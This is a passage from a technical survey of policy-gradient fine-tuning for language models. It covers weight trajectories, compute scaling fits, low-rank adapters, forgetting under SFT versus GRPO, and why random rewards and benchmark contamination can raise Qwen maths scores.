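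The accuracy of extrapolated models is better evidence, since extending a random walk shouldn't improve a model's maths. Improved accuracy shows that the early direction is useful, but it can occur even if the real path bends away from the prediction. Measuring the distance between predicted and actual weights would test straightness more directly. Wei and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that progress within the main subspace need not be linear, and train a predictor to model the curve. In RELEX's tests on the smallest model, a neural network predicted step 500 slightly better than a line did. The neural network scored 72.1%, the line 71.6% and a cubic curve 0.1%.

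### Predicting reward from compute

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for regularities in whole runs. They fitted performance on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting performance and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B = 1$, the run has made 80% of its possible gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times.

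The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For a run that reached 100,000 GPU-hours, the study's curves predicted later performance from the earlier part of the run. Some changes to the training recipe raised the performance ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly runs approached it.

Many quantities that rise and then level off would fit such a curve, so the successful prediction is stronger evidence than the fit. Straight weight paths don't explain the curve, because reward levels off during real training, while extending the weights along a line eventually lowers accuracy. The curve must be fitted to data from the start of a run, so it can't predict the ceiling for a new model before training begins.

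### Rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning

"Rank 1" means something different in LoRA than in RELEX. In RELEX, it means that a weight matrix moves along one line over time, but the change can have any rank. If training adds a growing multiple of the identity matrix, for instance, the path is straight and the change has full rank. A rank-1 LoRA adapter restricts the change itself to one column vector times one row vector. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produces sparse but nearly full-rank changes, so it isn't obvious that such a small adapter would be enough.

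In *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak reward on GSM8K and MATH with a rank-1 LoRA adapter as with full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. Qwen3-8B-Base also learned almost equally fast with adapters of different ranks on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. The experiments tuned the learning rate separately for each setup, and the best rate was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

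Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's training software, reports a successful reproduction on SmolLM3-3B, in which a rank-1 adapter matched the training reward of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. *Tina* also used LoRA to train reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights, which were competitive with other models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning.

Policies that earn equal reward can still differ. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found that higher-rank adapters moved the policy further from its reference in short runs on models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They also proved an upper bound on this divergence that grows slowly with rank, but only for a single-layer network trained on a classification task. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, going from rank 1 to rank 16 increases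 the bound's rank-dependent factor by only about 9%.

### Counting the information in rewards

Thinking Machines Lab had expected low-rank adapters to work because a policy gradient gets very little information from each answer. The argument goes as follows:

1. Given the current policy and a sampled answer, the log-probability gradient in the REINFORCE update is the same whatever the reward function is, so only the advantage carries information about the reward.
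2. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. It carries less if the outcome is predictable, such as 0.47 bits when the model succeeds 10% of the time.
3. The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits.
4. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. The adapter therefore has much more capacity than it needs to store everything the rewards could reveal.

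Comparing each answer with its group doesn't add information, because 32 right-or-wrong rewards still carry at most 32 bits. In SFT, every token can carry information, so at about one bit per token, a 1,000-token answer could supply a thousand times as much as a single reward. This fits the finding that low-rank adapters fall behind full fine-tuning in SFT on large datasets.

The argument shows that a rank-1 adapter can store enough information, but not that it can make the required change to the weights. For example, a single bit can specify whether to add the identity matrix to a weight matrix or subtract it, yet either change has full rank. Whether a rank-1 change is enough depends on how the pretrained model computes its answers, which the argument doesn't account for.

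Thinking Machines Lab's own results show that capacity isn't all that matters. In reinforcement learning on MATH, adapters on only the attention layers did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward layers. Yet even at rank 1, attention adapters for Llama-3.1-8B would have about a million parameters, more than the 320,000 bits available.

### Learning with 13 parameters

Training can also need far less information than the limit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one trainable number. It combines the two largest singular directions of each weight matrix using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the strength of each combination, and many layers can share the same trainable numbers. These are the principal directions that Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning avoids, so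 learning evidently doesn't require avoiding them.

GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits in bf16. Training sampled about 90,000 answers, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits of information, but most of the improvement fit into those 208 bits.

Part of this gain may come from formatting. In a second set of experiments, with different training and evaluation setups, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raised this to only 91.8%. Harder problems left more room for improvement. Across six maths benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the average gain from full training for this model, but only 29% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which hadn't had general instruction tuning. Reaching 80% with that model took about 100,000 parameters.

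Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly learns to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. The small number of parameters fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

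SFT reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT makes the model learn irrelevant details of the example answers, while rewards indicate what matters for success. But SFT also used answers from a fixed dataset, while GRPO used the model's own. Training the same adapter by SFT on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the source of the answers.

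## Less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Several research groups have found that policy gradient training causes less forgetting than SFT, even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. They attribute this mainly to training on the model's own current answers. More recent experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

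### Old skills at equal new-task accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. The SFT runs used maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tested the model's old skills, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

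Comparing one run of each method could mislead, because any method forgets little if it learns little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models per method, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. For each method, they drew a curve through the models with the best trade-offs between new and old skills. At the same new-task accuracy, GRPO kept more of the old skills. Its old-skill scores hardly changed as new-task accuracy rose, while SFT's fell. The gap was largest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses in old skills.

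### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the *new* task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

This *forward* divergence averages over the base model's answers, whereas the usual KL penalty is the *reverse* divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers.

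Testing a predictor takes many runs, so most of the evidence comes from a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must name a digit of the same parity, so an image of a 3 has five right answers. Before fine-tuning, the network also learned to classify clothing images, and its accuracy on them after fine-tuning measures forgetting. Across roughly 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in the forward divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence accounted for 93%, so the direction hardly mattered. Measures of how far the weights moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

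For the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relationship in its own experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on an arithmetic game produced a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points on other tasks, while SFT on general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. A given amount of divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of forgetting on every task.

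Divergence on the new task can't fully determine forgetting, because forgetting happens on other prompts, which in a lookup table wouldn't be affected at all. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the old task instead:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H\,\bar{D}}{2}}$$

$B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, average reward changes by at most 0.1 if the divergence is 0.0002 nats per token. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only if it tends to rise with divergence on the old task. Shared weights make this plausible but don't guarantee it.

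### Separating the data from the algorithm

In the toy task ParityMNIST, forgetting depends more on which right answers a network is trained on than on the loss function. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over right answers that is closest to the base model. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution, which they call the oracle, retained more old knowledge than GRPO did. SFT on answers from a GRPO-trained network matched that network's trade-off between new and old skills. SFT on arbitrary right labels, such as always answering 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, forgot much more.

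A test on the chemistry questions compared four training methods. Two used the model's own fresh answers: GRPO, and a version of REINFORCE that learns only from right answers. The other two used answers from outside the model: SFT, and SimPO, which learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Training on the model's own fresh answers caused less forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. This counts against Lai and colleagues' (2025) view that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the way GRPO weights answers.

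### The nearest-solution theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why training on fresh answers keeps the policy close to the base model. Suppose we sample answers from a policy $p$ and discard the wrong ones. The remaining answers follow the distribution $q^\star(y) = p(y)/p(S)$, where $S$ is the set of right answers and $p(S)$ is their total probability. For any distribution $q$ over right answers,

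$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^\star) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first term on the right is zero only if $q = q^\star$. So $q^\star$, which keeps the right answers in their original proportions, is the perfectly accurate policy nearest to $p$.

The theorem treats policy gradient training as a repetition of two steps:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current policy and rescale the right ones, which gives a target distribution.
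2. Fit the policy to that target.

With a right-or-wrong reward, each policy gradient step is a gradient step on the fit in step 2. According to the theorem, training converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest reverse divergence from the base model.

The result assumes a finite set of answers and an exponential family of policies, such as a softmax whose logits are linear in the parameters. It also assumes that some policy in the family is perfectly accurate, and that either every fit is exact or the fitting errors have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family. In addition, a softmax gives every answer some probability, so no softmax policy is perfectly accurate if wrong answers exist, and the result makes sense only for the limit that training approaches.

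### A test with two right answers

Suppose the base model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and one wrong answer 0.6. The table compares the probabilities that different kinds of training lead to, assuming a lookup-table policy, exact gradients and very small steps.

| Policy | Likelier right answer | Rarer right answer | Wrong answer | Reverse divergence from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
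| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Nearest solution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Natural gradient, in the limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradient, with the wrong answer at 1% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Plain gradient, in the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| SFT on the rarer right answer, in the limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The natural gradient preserves the 3:1 ratio between the right answers, so training reaches the nearest solution. The plain gradient increases this ratio, as in the earlier example with two equally good answers. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the ratio is about 24:1, and in the limit the more likely right answer has all the probability.

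This doesn't contradict the theorem, because one small gradient step is far from an exact fit. With the plain gradient, the error remaining after $t$ steps eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so the sum of the errors over all steps is infinite.

The theorem's condition that the total error be finite also seems too weak. Suppose the first fit ends with each right answer at about 0.5, an error of 0.13 nats, and every later fit is exact. The total error is then finite, but the policy stays at 0.5 and 0.5 and never reaches 0.75 and 0.25, because each round takes its proportions from the current policy, not the base model.

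The theorem therefore doesn't cover REINFORCE or GRPO as people run them, even on a lookup table. In this example, the plain gradient ends up much closer to the base model than SFT on the rarer answer does, but SFT on the likelier answer would end in the same place as the plain gradient, at 1.20 nats. The theory still gives a reason to expect training on the model's own answers to move the model less, but it doesn't predict exactly where the model ends up.

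### How learning a style can cause wrong answers

Training on correct answers can make a model wrong about something else, and divergence from the base model doesn't by itself explain how. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives an explanation for a simple classifier in which each answer has several equally correct wordings, such as "4" and "four".

SFT trains the classifier to prefer the same wordings as its teacher. Because prompts share weights, this also changes the scores of those wordings on old prompts. If the teacher's preference among wordings is stronger for one answer than for the other, that answer's preferred wording can score highest on old prompts where the answer is wrong. The reward in reinforcement learning doesn't depend on wording, so it doesn't train the classifier to copy the teacher's preference.

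Liang and colleagues proved that over a limited period of training, SFT causes errors on the old task while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof requires a starting policy that gives all correct wordings equal probability, the only case in which the plain gradient doesn't amplify existing differences in probability. Pretrained language models give some correct wordings much higher probability than others, so the result for reinforcement learning doesn't directly apply to them.

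### The mode-seeking explanation

Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the two directions of KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence from the distribution of target answers, which pushes the policy to cover every answer in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence from its ideal policy, which lets the policy concentrate on some good answers and ignore others. This is called *mode-seeking*, after the modes, or peaks, of a distribution.

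Mode-seeking could cause more forgetting if it leads the policy to abandon an old peak for a new one. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy had only a single peak, mode-seeking forgot slightly more than the SFT-like objective. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 with mode-seeking and 0.64 with the SFT-like objective.

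The result reversed when the policy started with two peaks. The mode-seeking objective moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while the SFT-like objective took probability from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12. But when the new task was further from the spare peak, the mode-seeking objective also began to cause forgetting.

In the simulation, old and new knowledge compete for probability in a single distribution. This leaves out an important feature of language models, which have a separate distribution for every prompt and forget because the prompts share weights. The argument also relies on the KL penalty to define an ideal policy, but the same paper finds that the penalty usually makes little difference to forgetting.

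### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on three new tasks: following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game called Countdown. The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model. Each cell in the table below gives the gain on the new task and then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

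| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

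REINFORCE forgot far less than SFT even without an advantage estimator, so GRPO's way of computing advantages can't be the main reason RL forgets less. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that removing it had only a small effect.

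The remaining candidate explanation is the use of fresh answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by running SFT on the model's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the initial model, forgetting was severe. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT matched the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than GRPO itself. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

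SFT on the initial model's own correct answers can still cause heavy forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the nearest-solution theory. Keeping only the base model's correct answers produces samples from $q^\star$, the same distribution as the oracle that worked well on ParityMNIST. But a model with 1 billion weights lost 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on such answers to MMLU questions, more than the 28.9 points it lost after SFT on the larger model's answers. The model probably overfitted to the few answers it saw for each prompt instead of learning their distribution, which would have carried it past $q^\star$ and further from the base model. Its divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO.

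### Retuning supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran four of these comparisons in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They first followed the published training script and used SFT learning rates 10 to 20 times higher than their GRPO learning rate. They then tried SFT with lower learning rates and smaller batches.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
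|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 9.3, 33.0 | 12.1, −0.6 | 12.0, 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 22.6, 25.9 | 18.2, 1.6 | 21.4, 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.3, 24.0 | 6.2, 2.7 | 8.7, 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 26.3, 20.8 | 24.6, 3.9 | 21.6, 0.3 |

*Gain on the new task, then average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.*

Retuning removed most of the forgetting in every case. On MMLU with the larger model, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost nothing on other tasks. GRPO still forgot less with the smaller model. The table shows only one GRPO configuration per task, so GRPO might also improve with tuning. The original comparison greatly overstated the difference between the methods, but the new one doesn't show that there is no difference.

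*RL's Razor* is less open to this objection because it compared the best trade-offs for both methods over similar ranges of learning rates. But its results conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues on the same chemistry task. *RL's Razor* found that SFT couldn't reach high accuracy without substantial forgetting in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34.6 points, with an average loss of only 1.4 points on old-skill benchmarks. Their learning rate and batch size were within the ranges tried in *RL's Razor*. Differences in the example answers or the old-skill benchmarks might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests this.

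Training on the model's own answers may still make forgetting easier to avoid. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns from the token probabilities of a copy that has seen the example answer. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of learning rates, though it too caused severe forgetting when the rate was too high. After tuning, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for SFT.

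*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more steps, and that mixing in some pretraining data allows faster training without much forgetting. In practice, many models still forget after SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points across the models tested.

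### When policy gradient training forgets

Luo and colleagues argue that many earlier tests were too easy because they used datasets that may have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL, which handles images and text, on five recent, less familiar tasks, one after another. The tasks included medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks | Average on eleven general benchmarks |
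|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

*Results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent. Before training, it averaged 59.5% on the general benchmarks.*

All three methods caused a lot of forgetting, and SFT caused the most. After GRPO, the model ended at 15.3% on the navigation task, below its 20.8% before any training. For this model, adding the usual KL penalty raised GRPO's final average from 48.5% to 52.2% and lowered accuracy just after learning by only 0.7 points, but the benefit wasn't consistent across the three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tested. They conclude that the penalty doesn't prevent forgetting, because it measures divergence on the current task's prompts.

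The paper's own method protects old tasks by marking the weights that changed most after each task and penalising further changes to them. This raised GSPO's final average from 55.9% to 67.3% with almost no loss on new tasks. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave only 56.2%, so some weights matter much more than others for retaining old skills, even though the overall distance that weights move predicts forgetting poorly.

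Evidence from robot-control models is mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained them on a sequence of tasks with reinforcement learning and saw little forgetting, but only when fresh answers were combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA adapters. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an older case in which the developers of Video PreTraining trained a game-playing model without the KL penalty. Its performance collapsed after early progress, which they attributed to the loss of skills it needed later in the task.

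Forgetting over long training runs is mostly untested. In their language-model comparisons, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* trained models with GRPO for only one or two passes over the data, much less training than some developers use for reasoning models. Nothing in the plain gradient pulls a policy back toward its base model, so a small loss of old skills in a short run could grow in a longer one.

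## Random rewards that raise test scores

Policy gradient training can raise a model's test scores even when the reward has nothing to do with its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining in mathematics, on maths questions. In one run, they rewarded each answer by coin toss instead of checking whether it was right. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other faulty rewards also raised accuracy.

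| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the base model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the base model's majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

*Gains in percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% before training.*

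The exact figures aren't very stable. Lambert, a co-author, gave earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

The effect also depends on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly when rewarded for incorrect answers or for formatting, but less reliably with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the two OLMo models made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers.

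### Why the average update is zero

A random reward is independent of the answer $y$, so its advantage $A$ is too, and the expected policy gradient splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0$$

The first factor is zero because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group and a coin toss gives every answer the same expected advantage. The second is zero because probabilities add up to one. A good model's rewarded answers are mostly right, but so are its penalised answers, so the rewards don't favour right answers on average. If 12 of 16 answers are right and the coin rewards 8, on average 6 of the rewarded answers and 6 of the penalised ones are right.

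Individual updates aren't zero, however. Each batch of coin tosses pushes the weights in a random direction, and the accumulated changes can alter average accuracy even if they favor no direction. Suppose a right answer has probability 0.1, and a random shift moves its logit up or down by 1 relative to the alternatives. Its probability becomes 0.232 or 0.039, which average 0.136. Starting from 0.9, the average would fall to 0.864, and starting from 0.5 it would stay the same. In this simple model, random movement tends to raise accuracy that starts low and reduce accuracy that starts high, so it wouldn't explain a gain in a model that starts near 50%.

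Luck is also a less likely explanation if the gain recurs across runs. Shao and colleagues gave random rewards with a probability of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in all four runs. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in 16. The improvement at 0.001 is especially odd because only about 1.6% of the groups of 16 answers contained any reward, or about one group in each batch of 64 questions.

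Random rewards are the extreme case of an unreliable checker. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, the expected gradient still favours right answers. A survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, describes an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH500 score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. When the rewards were flipped on half the questions, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing, consistent with the algebra. The experiment used PPO and a general-purpose model, so it doesn't contradict the gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it suggests that something more specific than reinforcement learning on noise produces them.

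### How clipping could supply a direction

Shao and colleagues' first candidate is clipping. Their standard setup takes eight gradient steps on each batch of answers, so clipping can take effect after the first step. As in PPO's objective, $\rho$ is a token's probability ratio and $\epsilon$ the clipping limit. While $\rho$ stays within the permitted band, random rewards and penalties push equally hard in opposite directions. Outside the band, clipping removes one of the two:

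$$\text{average push} = \mu \times \begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta\, \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\nabla_\theta\, \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the advantage with negative values set to zero. Only the penalties remain above the band, so the token's probability falls on average, while only the rewards remain below it, so the probability rises.

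The effect described so far only pulls the policy back toward where it was. The upper limit gives it a direction, because it restricts unlikely tokens but not the most likely ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token sampled at probability 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only raise its probability. A token sampled at 0.02 has a limit of 0.024. Once it passes that, only the penalties still apply, and they lower its probability again. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

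Their example overstates how much clipping raises the probability of likely tokens, because a fall from 0.85 to the lower limit of 0.68 should be rare within eight small steps. The effect on unlikely tokens seems more important. A rare token's logit has to rise by about 0.18 to reach the upper limit, but fall by about 0.22 to reach the lower one. Random movement will therefore reach the upper limit more often, which keeps the probabilities of rare tokens low. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that clipping positive updates lowers entropy.

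In Shao and colleagues' runs with random rewards, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose when clipping was on and stayed roughly constant when it was off.

### A habit worth strengthening

More predictable output improves accuracy only if the model's usual way of answering is a good one. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH500 contained Python code. The model wrote the code's supposed output itself, without the code being run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

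If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised total accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half the observed gain. Some of the rest may come from fewer answers ending in repetition. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that about 20% of this model's MATH500 answers end this way, which can prevent it from giving a final answer.

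Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making each model begin its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Without any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. An OLMo-2 model that had been through SFT already used code in 98.0% of its answers. Only 21.0% of those were right, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code, so strengthening the habit wouldn't help. Differences like these could explain why the same algorithm with the same random reward gives such different results across model families.

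Clipping and habits are separate parts of the explanation, and the evidence for clipping is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and saw no reliable improvement. Two of these changed the batch sizes so that each batch got only one gradient step. This also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs could have failed because they had too little training. The third switched clipping off in the code. Its results varied widely with the random seed, but some runs reached high accuracy, so clipping is not necessary for a large gain, though it may make one more likely.

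The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation, but they still caution that the habits it can amplify depend heavily on the model.

### Problems the model has already seen

Part of the explanation may be *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems. Pretraining data comes largely from the web, which contains many benchmark problems and their solutions. A model that has trained on the test problems may score well from memory.

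*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
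|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.*

The contrast between older and newer problems is hard to explain without contamination. Shao and colleagues' own results show a similar difference. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the faulty and weak rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

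Wu and colleagues then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so no model could have memorised the answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's accuracy. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this idea, proposing that training on faulty rewards switches the model from general reasoning to recalling stored answers.

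The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen models saw many of these problems in pretraining. The evidence that retrieval causes the gains is weaker, because RandomCalculation is not just newer than MATH500 but also a different kind of task. One of its example answers is 8586.00036544592, which the model must work out without a calculator. Habits that help with competition problems may not help with this kind of arithmetic, even if they have nothing to do with memory.

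A better comparison would use problems of the same kind as the originals, with new numbers. Shao and colleagues report that the base model stays accurate on benchmark problems with changed numbers, but stops using code when a problem is retold as a different story. In an Interconnects post, Lambert infers that Qwen may have trained on close copies of the test questions with different numbers. Under this looser form of contamination, the model would have learned a method for that type of question, so random rewards could raise its score without making it recall any particular answer.

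### A low starting score

Part of the gain may arise because the test understates the base model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much worse when its prompt uses the official chat template, the fixed text that marks up a conversation. The base model was not trained on such templates. After reinforcement learning, scores mostly rose to about what the base model already scored without the template. Training on random rewards would then partly be teaching the model to handle the template.

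The model is very sensitive to the wording of its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post on the experiment by Shao and colleagues, describes an irrelevant prompt that raises the untrained model's MATH500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards. In the one-example study, adding one worked example to the prompt raised the same model's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on random rewards raised it from 49.4% to about 70.8%. The two evaluations differ, so a gap of a few points between them means little, but prompting alone can clearly produce a gain of this size.

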